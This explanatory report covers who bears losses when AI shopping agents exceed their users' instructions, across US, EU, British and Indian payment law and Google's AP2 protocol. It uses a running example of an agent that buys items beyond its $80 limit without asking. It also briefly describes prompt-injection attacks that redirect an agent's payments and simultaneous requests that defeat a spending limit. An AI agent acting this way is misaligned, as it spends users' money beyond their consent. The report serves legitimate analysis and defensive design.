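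In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama appeal court considered an agent who had exceeded his limit. Robert Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. Martin had also written to American Express, asking it not to let the charges on his account exceed $1,000. The next statements showed about $5,300. The court held that a cardholder who voluntarily lets somebody else use a card, without fraud or duress, has authorised the use, whatever limit the two agreed on. The judges worried that dishonest cardholders would otherwise let their friends run up large bills and then pay only $50.

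In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company that leased a jet let the chief pilot use its credit card for fuel. The company claimed that he could use the card only for flights carrying its own executives, but he also charged about $89,000 for chartered flights. The federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because the pilot had apparent authority. Pilots customarily carried such cards, and nothing about the purchases gave the fuel sellers reason to distinguish charter flights from others.

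The Alabama court asked only whether the cardholder had handed over the card. The New York court also considered what the seller could see, which follows the words of the regulation more closely. If the user tells only the agent about the $80 limit, the shop has no reason to suspect that the blender is forbidden, and the user probably owes the price under either approach. The results could differ if the user records a $100 limit with the shop, as Walmart's Agent Profiles allow, and the shop still accepts the agent's order for the blender. The shop then can't reasonably believe that the agent has authority to buy it, and under the reasoning in *Towers*, the charge would be unauthorised once the user sends the blender back. For debit cards, however, the CFPB's comment makes no exception for limits that the shop knew about.

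A cardholder can also create apparent authority by paying bills without checking them. In an opinion on FindLaw, the federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of DBI, an architecture firm whose accounting manager charged about $135,000 of personal purchases to its American Express card over ten months while the firm paid every statement in full. The court held that repeated payment, after a reasonable chance to examine the statements, gave the manager apparent authority for later charges. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide when that authority began. An AI agent's user who pays card statements without checking them, perhaps because they use the agent to avoid such chores, runs the same risk.

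### Disputing the goods instead of the payment

A credit card user can dispute a purchase without claiming that the agent lacked authority. Under section 1026.13 of Regulation Z, billing errors include a charge for goods that "the consumer or the consumer's designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The user must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer must investigate within two billing cycles. The user can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

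Regulation E has no equivalent for goods. Its error-correction procedure covers unauthorised and incorrect transfers, but a payment of exactly $75 to the shop the agent chose is not incorrect just because the ink is useless. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) lists this difference between credit and debit cards among the main points of a November banking conference.

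Goodwin warns merchants that consumers who dislike what an agent chose have an incentive to describe this as a failure of acceptance or delivery. The wording of the regulation gives these consumers less help than the warning suggests. The shop delivered the ink that the agent ordered. If the agent counts as the consumer's designee, the shop can argue that the agent accepted the goods, though a program that never receives the parcel fits that role poorly. If the user refuses the parcel at the door, nobody has accepted it in the ordinary sense, but under sales law a buyer who rejects goods that match the order usually breaches the contract. The official comments also exclude disputes about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted.

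Section 1026.12(c), reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, also lets a cardholder withhold payment from the issuer because of a claim against the shop. The cardholder must first try in good faith to resolve the problem with the shop. The purchase must cost more than $50 and must normally have been made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and state law determines where an online purchase takes place. The household's purchases all cost more than $50, but the cardholder needs a valid claim against the shop, such as for a blender that doesn't work. A shop that supplies the ink ordered has done nothing wrong, even if the ink doesn't suit the household.

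Small businesses have only part of this protection. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* explains that the rules on unauthorised use also cover cards for business purposes, which is why the jet company could rely on them. But only consumers have the rights to dispute the goods.

### Payments by businesses

Article 4A covers payment orders, which are a customer's instructions to a bank to pay somebody else. Under section 4A-202, an order is authorised if the customer approved it or is bound by it "under the law of agency", so the rules on actual and apparent authority apply directly. A company can therefore be bound by a payment order from its AI agent if it would have been bound by the same order from a human employee.

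An official comment on section 4A-203 of Article 4A explains that agency law is of little help with electronic payment orders, because the bank cannot tell who sent the message or whether that person had authority. Section 4A-202 therefore also lets the bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as codes or a telephone call. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

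A customer can avoid this result under section 4A-203 by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with its payments, or from anyone who got into its systems or obtained the codes from a source it controlled. This exception won't help a company whose AI agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, even if the company took reasonable care, because the company gave the agent the codes and the attacker worked through the company's own system.

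Article 4A lets a business make its payment limits binding on the bank, which Regulation E doesn't let a consumer do. The bank must follow the security procedure and any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept. For example, a firm can instruct its bank in writing not to pay any supplier more than $5,000 without calling the finance director. If the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act on the instruction, and the instruction doesn't conflict with their written agreement, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to charge the firm for an order that breaks the limit. The firm doesn't get this protection if it gives the instruction only to its AI agent.

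### What regulators have said

By early December 2026, no federal regulator had settled how these rules apply to AI agents. The CFPB's comments on unauthorised transfers still use a family member and a co-worker as examples and don't mention software. According to National Law Review, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification.

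The CFPB's main open proposal on related questions concerns access to account data. In October 2024 it issued a rule requiring banks to share customers' data with third parties the customers authorise. A court blocked enforcement of the rule, and the CFPB sent a proposed revision to the White House for review in August 2026. One unresolved question is who qualifies as a consumer's authorised representative. The answer could determine how an AI agent may access an account, but wouldn't by itself determine who pays for a bad purchase.

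Two governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have addressed the subject in speeches. In September, Christopher Waller asked who is liable when an agent makes an incorrect purchase but did not answer the question, according to The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). In November, Michael Barr said that large banks were already encountering agents that tried to act in customers' accounts, and could not verify whether the customers had consented. He called for explicit verification of consent to each specific action and for technical limits on agents, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Taken literally, Barr's proposal would leave little room for standing authority, since a household would have to approve every purchase, even routine ones such as detergent.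 Barr was speaking for himself, and the Federal Reserve no longer writes Regulations E and Z.

Other officials have talked more about AI companies than about banks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Two months later a Treasury nominee, Rebekah Jurata, declined to tell senators who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, citing "a lot of unanswered questions". According to PYMNTS, an enforcement lawyer from New York argued at the November banking conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. None of these statements changes the bank's position under Regulation E, which is separate from any claim against the agent platform. The courts may have to resolve the question first, since financial services lawyers expect the agents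 to lead to litigation (Hill, 2026, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

### The three purchases by payment method

The table gives the likely position between the payer and the bank if an AI agent made the three purchases and the payer told nobody else about the $80 limit. It assumes the goods arrived as ordered and a court would apply the rules for human agents. In the last row, a small firm gave the same instructions for its office and let the agent send payments from its business account.

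| How the agent pays | A: detergent, $60 | B: blender, $140, bought without asking | C: ink for a printer the payer doesn't own, $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card (Regulation E) | Authorised | No refund, because the payer gave the agent the card and had not notified the bank | No refund, and no right to dispute the goods |
| Bank debit (Regulation E and Nacha's standing authorization) | Authorised, if the agent's order is an agreed way to start a debit | Open to dispute, if the payer returns the blender | Probably authorised, if the agent read its instructions reasonably |
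| Credit card (Regulation Z) | Authorised | Probably authorised, because the agent appeared to have authority; stronger case for a refund if the shop knew the limit | Probably authorised; weak billing dispute, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered |
| Business payment order (Article 4A) | Authorised | Binding if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure; the firm could have avoided this by giving the bank the limit in writing | Binding on the same basis, and a written $80 limit would not have stopped it |

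## Do European, British and Indian payment rules accept consent given in advance?

Under European law, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and that consent can cover one payment or a series. The rule is in Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has covered cards, bank transfers and direct debits since 2018. Britain wrote the same rule into regulation 67 of its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept it after leaving the EU. In American consumer payment law, by contrast, much depends on whether the payer gave the agent a card.

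Under both laws, the payer must consent in a form agreed with the issuer. Telling an AI agent to keep the household stocked doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because the issuer never sees the instruction. The user must consent separately to the agent's shopping and, in a form the issuer accepts, to the payments. The user can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, and later payments in the series then count as unauthorised.

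If a payer denies having authorised a payment, the issuer must prove that the payer did. If it can't, it must normally refund the payer by the end of the next business day.

Neither law settles what happens when an agent exceeds a limited authority, so the question is left to national law. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides British consumers' complaints against their banks, has sometimes applied apparent authority, so a customer who gives a relative a card and PIN for one purchase may have to accept the relative's other purchases. The result resembles the American rule for debit cards, but the ombudsman decides each case on its facts.

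### An exact amount and an exact payee

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must prove their identity with independent elements from two of three categories: something only they know (such as a passcode), something only they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. In a typical online purchase, the issuer's app shows the payer "€60" and the shop's name. The payer confirms with a fingerprint, and the issuer generates a code that works only for that payment and becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of the law due to replace PSD2, keeps this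 requirement to make payers aware of what they are authorising and to prevent fraudsters from altering a payment between the order and the approval.

This conflicts with consent to a series. When a user tells an agent on Monday to buy whatever the household runs out of, there is no amount or payee to link yet. When the agent finds detergent on Thursday, both exist, but the user is no longer involved. The consent rule allows the user to approve the whole series on Monday, but the authentication rule would require the user to authenticate every purchase.

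Giving the agent the passcode and access to the phone doesn't solve the problem, because payers must take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. An issuer can refuse to refund an unauthorised payment if the payer broke this duty intentionally or through gross negligence. A payer who gives an agent the means to authenticate therefore risks being refused a refund if somebody else takes control of the agent.

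### Ways round approving every payment

The EU's technical standards for PSD2 allow several exceptions to strong customer authentication, and payments started by the payee fall outside the requirement altogether. Britain has similar exceptions. The amounts in the table are from the EU standards.

| Type of payment | What the payer settles in advance | What a shopping agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
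| Recurring payment | The payee and a fixed amount, confirmed with strong authentication at the start | Pay for a detergent subscription, but not for orders that vary |
| Payment to a trusted beneficiary | The payee, on a list the payer keeps with the issuer | Spend varying amounts at one regular grocer, if the issuer offers such a list |
| Low-value online payment | Nothing | Make payments of up to €30, until the payer has to authenticate again after five payments or €100 in total |
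| Low-risk online payment | Nothing | Make payments of up to €500, if the payment firm's fraud rate is low and the payment looks normal |
| Merchant-initiated payment | A mandate allowing the payee to charge the payer | Nothing directly, because the payee has to start the payment |

None of the first four exceptions suits an agent that chooses among shops. A trusted-beneficiary list comes closest, but the user must name every shop beforehand, so it doesn't cover shops the user has never heard of. The exceptions for low-value and low-risk payments cover any shop, but the agent can't rely on them because issuers may ask for authentication whenever they consider it necessary. Both are also based on the risk of fraud, not on whether an honest agent has understood what its user wants.

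### Who starts the payment?

Merchant-initiated payments are the most important exception to the authentication rule, and are already used for gym memberships, phone bills and many other subscriptions. The payer authenticates once, when setting up the mandate online, and the merchant then charges the card without asking each time. PSD2 doesn't define these payments. Regulators inferred the exception from the requirement that payers authenticate payments they start themselves.

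Under the definition in the agreed text of the new law, the payer must have given the payee a mandate, based on an agreement between them for products or services, and must not need to do anything specific to trigger each payment. The payments can go through without strong authentication only if the payer has no "interaction or involvement" when they start. The Council of the EU wants the clearer definition because firms disagree about what qualifies, and some have abused the exception to avoid authentication.

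Amazon's Auto Buy seems to fit this definition, because the shop's own software starts the payment when the price falls to the customer's target. An independent agent that watches the same price and places the same order acts for the payer, and the new law's definition of a payment includes orders placed on the payer's behalf. If the agent's click counts as the payer's action, the customer has to authenticate. The shop's own agent can then buy without interrupting the customer, but a competing agent with the same instructions can't. Nacha's "standing authorization" does almost the opposite, favouring the consumer's agent over the merchant's software.

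An agent platform could avoid the European difficulty by becoming the payee. The user would give the platform a mandate, and the platform would charge the user €60 and buy the detergent with its own money. The issuer would then treat the platform as the merchant, so any chargeback would fall on the platform instead of the shop. It is less clear whether regulators would accept this. The mandate would have to be based on a genuine service that the platform provides, and merely passing payments along would look like the kind of avoidance the new definition is meant to stop.

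### Refunds for a surprising amount

European law gives payers one protection that an American debit card user lacks. Under Article 76 of PSD2, a payer can recover a payment that they *did* authorise, if the payee started it or it passed through the payee, as card payments do. The payer must meet two conditions:

- The authorisation did not specify the exact amount.
- The amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, the terms of their contract with the issuer and the circumstances.

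The issuer can ask the payer to prove that both conditions are met. The payer has eight weeks from the date of the charge to claim a full refund, and the issuer then has ten business days to pay it or explain its refusal. For direct debits in euros, the payer can claim within the eight weeks without giving a reason. In Britain, regulation 79 contains the rule with two conditions.

This rule suits standing authority well because the payer doesn't have to predict what might go wrong. A hotel guest who leaves card details for the minibar has authorised a charge of unknown size but can still dispute a €900 charge. The same reasoning could help a user whose agent suddenly spends far more than usual.

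But the rule compares only amounts, so an agent that pays an ordinary price for something useless hasn't exceeded what the payer could expect to pay. According to the Council of the EU, a payer and issuer may also agree to exclude these refunds if the payer gave permission directly to the issuer, or received information about the payment at least four weeks beforehand. Four weeks' notice seems reasonable for an annual insurance premium, but an agent buying detergent won't have chosen what to buy that far ahead.

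### What the new EU Regulation changes

The Payment Services Regulation will replace most of PSD2 and, unlike PSD2, will apply directly in every member state without being written into national law. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee approved the Regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is due to vote on about 14 December 2026. Parliament can amend or reject the text only with an absolute majority of its members. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the Regulation enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029, so PSD2 will govern AI agents' payments for about two more years.

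The agreed text still lets a payer consent to a series of payments and withdraw that consent. Its rules on consent, authentication and refunds don't mention AI agents. It mentions artificial intelligence in connection with fraud detection, and it uses "agent" to mean a firm or person who provides payment services on a payment company's behalf. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), a lawyers' summary from November, lists measures on fraud, online platforms, open banking and cash withdrawals, but none on AI agents. The negotiators settled the main points in November 2025, before most current shopping agents existed.

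Several of the general rules will still affect agents, and the most useful one for the household concerns spending limits. Under PSD2, issuers and payers may agree on limits for a card. The new text requires issuers to offer them, and the payer decides whether a limit applies to each payment or to a period such as a month. Limits can differ between cards, and an issuer must refuse any payment that exceeds its card's limit. A user could therefore get a separate card for the agent, with a limit of €80 per payment and €300 per month.

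Raising a limit remotely requires strong authentication and, unless the user has changed the setting, takes effect only after four hours. An agent could therefore not raise its own limit without the user's credentials. Under the US rules described earlier, only business customers could bind the bank to such limits.

Under the new text, a payment is also unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the payer's consent. The text gives the example of a fraudster who uses stolen credentials, but the wording may also cover a prompt injection attack that makes an agent pay the attacker instead of the shop. An American debit card user would have trouble recovering that money, because the user gave the agent the card. A European user has a better argument, because the attacker modified the payment without consent. That argument is weaker if the agent simply ignored an instruction,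 because the user did consent to the agent making purchases.

The Regulation's new refund for impersonation fraud may not apply when the fraudster deceives a consumer's software agent. It covers a consumer manipulated by a fraudster who poses as the consumer's bank and appears to use the bank's phone number, website or other channels. If the fake message deceives a program that reads the consumer's email, nobody has manipulated the consumer. A court might treat the program as the consumer's instrument and allow the refund, but the text doesn't require this.

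### Mandates for transfers from a bank account

The EU will also allow something like a merchant-initiated payment without a card. A shop could ask the payer's bank for repeated transfers of varying amounts, and the payer would authenticate only once. The payer and the shop must have agreed how often the shop may ask, how much it may ask for, and in what circumstances the amount can change. The payer must also have instructed the bank to follow that agreement, and each transfer must start without further action by the payer. According to the Council of the EU, this should be possible as soon as the Regulation enters into force, without the 21-month wait.

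A grocer could use this for a weekly order of varying size. It suits an independent agent less well, because the agreement is with one payee, who makes the request.

An agent platform that wants to pay directly from users' bank accounts would probably need a licence as a payment initiation provider, a firm that places payment orders at the user's request on an account held at another institution. Under the new text, such a provider cannot hold the user's money or change the amount or payee. Each online payment still needs authentication linked to its amount and payee, unless an exception applies. The bank must give the provider access and may not check whether the user consented. JPMorgan Chase and the other American banks that shut out agents in October 2026 would have much less freedom to do so in Europe if the platform had a licence and used the official interface.

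Users would also have clearer remedies. The bank would have to refund an unauthorised payment first, then recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. A dashboard at the bank would show which providers have consent and let the user withdraw it. This would avoid a dispute that could arise under Wells Fargo's terms, in which a customer has revoked an agent's permission but the bank can't see that.

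The new Regulation also excludes payments through a commercial agent who acts for only one side and has real scope to negotiate or conclude the purchase. A shopping platform that receives a user's money and decides where to spend it might qualify. In that case, the rules would probably cover the user's payment to the platform but not what the platform does with the money afterwards. A platform that acts for both buyers and shops can't use this exclusion. Taking commission from shops could therefore disqualify a platform, depending on how the European Banking Authority interprets acting for one side in the guidelines it must issue.

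### The three purchases in the EU

Suppose the household lives in the EU and has given its agent the same instructions in euros: spend up to €300 a month and ask before buying anything over €80.

If the issuer asks the user to approve every payment, the user sees €60, €140 and €75, each with a shop's name. The detergent causes no difficulty. The €140 should alert the user to the blender, and a user who approves it without reading has still consented. But a payment approval shows the amount and the payee and needn't show the goods. If the agent buys the printer ink from a shop that also sells groceries, €75 will look like an ordinary order. The user can therefore approve purchase C without noticing the ink, even under the strictest European form of consent.

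If the user has instead given the platform a mandate to charge the card, the detergent is authorised without further approval. If the mandate sets only a monthly limit, the blender is probably authorised too, because the €80 instruction isn't part of what the user agreed with the issuer. The user can then try the refund right for surprising amounts. A charge of €140 is a plausible surprise if earlier charges were all between €20 and €75, but the issuer could answer that a user who permits €300 a month should expect a single payment of that size. The user has no such claim for the ink, because €75 is an ordinary amount.

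From late 2028, a card with an €80 limit per payment would block the blender but allow the ink at €75. It would also block a blender that the user wanted, until the user raised the limit, because a card limit blocks a payment without giving the user a chance to approve it.

For purchase C, the better remedy in Europe is against the shop. Consumers can generally cancel an online purchase, including unopened ink, within 14 days without giving a reason. A shop selling to this household would therefore have to take the ink back, which the shop in the original example refused to do. Britain has the same cancellation period. The user must still notice the mistake in time and may have to pay the return postage.

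### Britain's plans

Britain is reconsidering its payment rules with AI agents in mind. The Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the 2017 Regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents. Question 15 asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but the consultation doesn't offer its own answer on liability.

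The government is more definite about authentication, where it has committed to start repealing the regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, can write rules based on outcomes. An earlier review had found that the detailed technical standards reduced fraud but made payments burdensome for customers. An outcome-based rule might require issuers to keep fraud low without requiring a code tied to each amount and payee. That would remove the main legal obstacle to standing authority. The FCA could also decide to keep requiring such codes for large payments or unfamiliar payees, where fraud does most harm.

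Removing the link would leave open how an issuer learns what the user permitted. On this question, the consultation has a proposal that fits agents surprisingly well, concerning variable recurring payments, which are repeated bank transfers of changing amounts under one permission. The government intends to create a new right of access for these payments. One version would require a bank, if a payment initiation provider asks, to let it lodge a mandate for a series of payments that the provider will start.

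The EU's new recurring transfers depend on requests from the shop being paid. Under the British proposal, the mandate would belong to a provider that can act for the payer, so an agent platform with the right licence might be able to lodge one mandate and use it at many shops. Britain's open banking standards already let such a mandate cap each payment and the total for a period. A bank holding a mandate with an £80 cap would refuse the blender, and it couldn't later claim that it didn't know the limit.

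The UK government's consultation leaves open whether a mandate under this right would have to name the payees, which would determine whether it could cover a shopping agent's purchases or only regular bills. The consultation discusses AI agents in a different chapter and doesn't connect them to the proposal.

The FCA's board separately commissioned a review of AI in consumer finance, led by Sheldon Mills and published in the same month. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have in relation to AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, much as a payer confirms a purchase in a banking app. An observer sets limits and monitors what the AI does within them. Mills expects people to move towards the later roles as AI improves, but expects few financial services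 to become fully autonomous. He also expects the hard questions to shift from accuracy to consent, accountability and redress.

The fifth of the review's seven recommendations is for the FCA to "enable the foundations for agentic finance". Mills thinks regulators should speed up the groundwork for safe delegation without rushing to write rules. The recommendations are not binding, and the FCA's board and executives will decide which to adopt. British law already lets a payer consent in advance and then only observe the payments, though its authentication rules still mostly expect the payer to approve each one.

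### Delegated payments in India

India makes the choice between the two kinds of consent more visible to the payer than the EU or Britain does. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), moves money instantly between bank accounts through phone apps, and the payer normally enters a PIN for each payment. In August 2024, NPCI introduced UPI Circle, which lets an account holder (the "primary user") allow someone else to pay from the account. An account holder might use it for a parent who finds the apps difficult, or an employee who buys supplies.

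The primary user chooses between full and partial delegation. Under full delegation, the secondary user makes payments without further approval. At launch, NPCI capped these payments at 5,000 rupees each and 15,000 rupees per month. Under partial delegation, the secondary user only starts the payment, and the primary user completes it with their own PIN. These payments are subject to the ordinary UPI limits, which are much higher.

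The design solves several problems in the other systems. The primary user gives permission through the payment system, so the bank doesn't have to guess whether a relative with a card was allowed to use it. The secondary user authenticates with their own phone and never learns the primary user's PIN. A person can act as secondary user for only one primary user, and a primary user can appoint at most five secondary users.

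NPCI designed Circle for human delegates, who authenticate with an app passcode or fingerprint. An AI agent could take the secondary user's place only if NPCI and the banks found another way to identify it. In October 2025, NPCI, the Indian payments company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot of purchases through ChatGPT that used a different feature, UPI Reserve Pay. It lets a user set aside money for a particular merchant, who can then collect several payments from it. The user fixes the merchant and the total in advance, but not the individual orders, much like giving an agent $100 to spend at Walmart.

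The caps at Circle's launch would be tight for the household in the example. At recent exchange rates, 5,000 rupees is between $50 and $60, so a human assistant with full delegation couldn't buy even the $60 of detergent. With partial delegation, the user would have to approve all three purchases. Full delegation would let the assistant make smaller purchases alone, but only up to 15,000 rupees a month, well under the household's $300. A limit this low restricts the damage from a bad purchase, such as the ink, but leaves the user to approve most of the month's shopping.

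## How do card networks and payment protocols record what the user authorised?

Under India's UPI Circle, the bank knows how much a delegate may spend but not what the delegate may buy. In an ordinary card payment, the issuer likewise never sees the goods or the user's instructions. Payment and AI companies are now designing records to supply this missing information. One of the most detailed designs is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets rules for the messages that an AI agent, a shop and the payment firms exchange during a purchase.

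The current version of AP2, 0.2, is still a draft. Google released it in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for the standards behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is drawing on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a compatible system from Google and Mastercard that keeps a tamper-proof log, to develop its own payment standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample programs that use imitation payment firms, and it describes the delegation of whole purchases as something expected "in the near future". A shop that uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online orders, can announce that it accepts AP2 records, but the feature works only if the agent platform supports it too.

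### Open and closed mandates

AP2 relies on digital signatures and hashes. Someone signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed it and whether the text has changed since. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing a single character of the document changes the hash.

AP2 uses two signed records, called mandates, for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, and the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase before the agent has found it, so it records standing authority. A closed mandate approves one finished cart at one price. If the user signs it, it records consent to that specific transaction.

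The user approves mandates on a screen called the trusted surface, which must run on ordinary code without a language model. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

### Buying detergent with the user present

Suppose the agent finds the $60 detergent while the user is looking at the phone. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps.

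1. The agent fills a cart at the shop, and the shop signs a record of it.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that cart. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves with a fingerprint, for example, and it then signs both.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the firm that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet. The firm checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase, which it may obtain from the card network.
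4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the cart and asks its payment processor to take the money.
5. The processor checks the payment mandate and the charge goes ahead. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed cart. If the shop raises the price to $65 after the user has approved, the new cart's hash will match neither mandate. The hash also lets payment firms process the charge without seeing what the user bought. The wallet receives the $60 total, the shop's name and the card details, while the shop sees the order for detergent. If the user later disputes the charge, an arbiter can compare the two mandates and confirm that this $60 paid for this detergent.

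A receipt contains the hash of the mandate it was issued for and, if the purchase succeeded, an order or payment number. A shop that rejects a mandate also returns a receipt, with an error code, so the record includes failed attempts.

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, explains how an arbiter should check these records, but does not set out how long firms must keep them or how anyone else can obtain them. A user who disputes a purchase months later would depend on each firm's own practice.

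### Buying detergent with the user absent

If the user wants the agent to buy without asking, the trusted surface shows them open mandates instead. These contain limits, which AP2 calls constraints, and the agent's public key, which prevents other programs from using the mandates. They should expire as early as the task allows. The user approves them in advance and doesn't need to be present when the agent buys.

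When the agent later finds detergent, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the limits on shops and goods, and the payment firms check those on amounts, payees and dates. So the agent has signed for this purchase, while the user has signed only for the limits. The payment mandate still names an exact amount and payee, as European authentication rules require, but nobody showed them to the user.

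A firm that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the cart directly. A shop can also require this approval if it is unsure whether its goods are what the user wanted.

To protect privacy, the agent shows each firm only the parts of the open mandate that firm needs, so a grocer does not learn which other shops are on the list. This complicates the agency law rule that a seller can't rely on apparent authority beyond a limit it knows about. An $80 limit belongs in the payment mandate, which the shop's processor checks but the shop may never read. A court might have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counts as the shop's.

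The protocol suits one-off purchases better than recurring household shopping. In the documentation's examples, an agent acts for an absent user who wants a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, or two concert tickets for up to $1,000. A sample mandate for limited-edition trainers lasts one hour. The specification forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, because otherwise it could buy several carts on one approval. Yet the documentation also describes payment mandates that an agent can reuse up to a set number of times within a budget, which is what a household needs. Version 0.2 doesn't fully explain how these reusable mandates fit with the restriction on presenting an open mandate again.

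### A mandate for the household

Assuming that reuse works as the documentation describes, the user's instruction could become the following payment mandate.

| Term | Sample entry | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 to 31 December 2026 | Payment firms |
| Shops | A supermarket, a pharmacy and a department store, each named | Payment firms, and the shop if the checkout mandate has the same list |
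| Card | The card the user stored for the agent | Payment firms |
| Each purchase | Up to $80 | Payment firms |
| All purchases together | Up to $300 | A payment firm that keeps a running total |
| Number of purchases | Up to 12, on any dates in the period | A payment firm that keeps count |

The budget is a running total that never resets, so the user would need to sign a new mandate each month. AP2 specifies the limit on a single purchase in cents, but one of its examples uses dollars, and a firm that read the example's "80" as cents would block any purchase over 80 cents.

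The table contains no instruction to ask about purchases over $80, because the limit already means the agent needs the user's approval for them. The agent can't use this mandate to buy the blender, but it can show the user the cart and ask for direct approval. A card with a fixed limit, such as EU issuers will have to offer, would just decline the payment.

"Keep the household stocked" is harder to translate into AP2's constraints. The constraint on goods is a list of acceptable products, identified by product number, with a quantity for each. It has no category for household supplies. In one of the documentation's own examples, a concertgoer wants seats close to the main stage, but none of the constraints in the draft describes "close".

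The user could add to the checkout mandate a list of products or a rule that the agent may buy only returnable goods. The results would differ for the three purchases.

| Mandate | A: detergent, $60 | B: blender, $140 | C: printer ink, $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the table above | Allowed | Blocked until the user approves | Allowed |
| Same limits, plus a product list with the detergent on it | Allowed | Blocked until the user approves | Blocked until the user approves |
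| Same limits, plus "returnable goods only" | Allowed, if the shop takes detergent back | Blocked until the user approves | Blocked until the user approves |

The limits alone catch the blender and miss the ink, because nothing is wrong with the ink's price, shop or date.

A product list rules out the ink, but it is very inconvenient. The cart must match the list exactly, so an agent with a list for detergent can't add toothpaste. It also can't switch to another brand when the shop runs out, unless the user listed that brand as an alternative. Each list covers only one cart. A user who has chosen the goods, the quantity and the shops has left the agent little to decide except the day and the final price, much as with Amazon's Auto Buy.

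AP2 does not include the rule about returnable goods, but it lets anyone add a constraint by specifying its name, its format and how firms should check it. The check would be simple, since the documentation's sample cart already has an entry for the shop's return policy. Wagman suggests a similar term, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", as an example of a mandate that captures what the user cares about. But until shops supported the constraint, they would have to reject even the detergent purchase and send the user an approval request.

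This rule blocks purchase C regardless of which printer the user owns. The agent could still buy the wrong ink from a shop that accepts returns, but the user could send it back. That is probably good enough for most households, and a shop's returns policy is much easier to check than whether the user owns the right printer.

The $300 budget works only if someone adds up the purchases correctly. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, point out that two requests made at the same moment can defeat a limit if both read the same balance. Their system sets aside the money for one request before it considers the next. AP2 instead forbids the agent to submit overlapping purchases and says that payment firms "may" reject them. Because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, it would be safer if it required the firms to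 reject overlapping purchases.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that whoever controlled the key approved its exact wording. With the rest of the AP2 records, it also lets an arbiter establish what the shop offered and whether the purchase stayed within the limits. This would settle some ordinary disputes. For example, a user who claims the limit was $50 would have to explain why the signed mandate sets it at $80.

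AP2 allows mandates to be signed in two ways. The user can approve them with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as their bank. Alternatively, the agent platform can show the mandate on its own screen and sign with its own key once the user agrees. In the second case, the signature proves that the platform recorded an approval. That may be enough for a shop that trusts the platform, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the platform, because the platform produced it.

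Neither arrangement proves that the agent understood the user. The agent drafts the mandate from the conversation, so a user who asks for "the usual detergent" may unknowingly approve the product number of a different product. To catch such mistakes, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before the user approves. But if the user misses the mistake, the agent's misreading becomes the user's signed instruction, which is harder to challenge than an unsigned one.

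The signature also can't show that the agent chose well within its limits. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. A better mandate could have included the dates and the bags, but no mandate can show whether the agent picked the hotel because it suited the family or because somebody paid the platform to recommend it.

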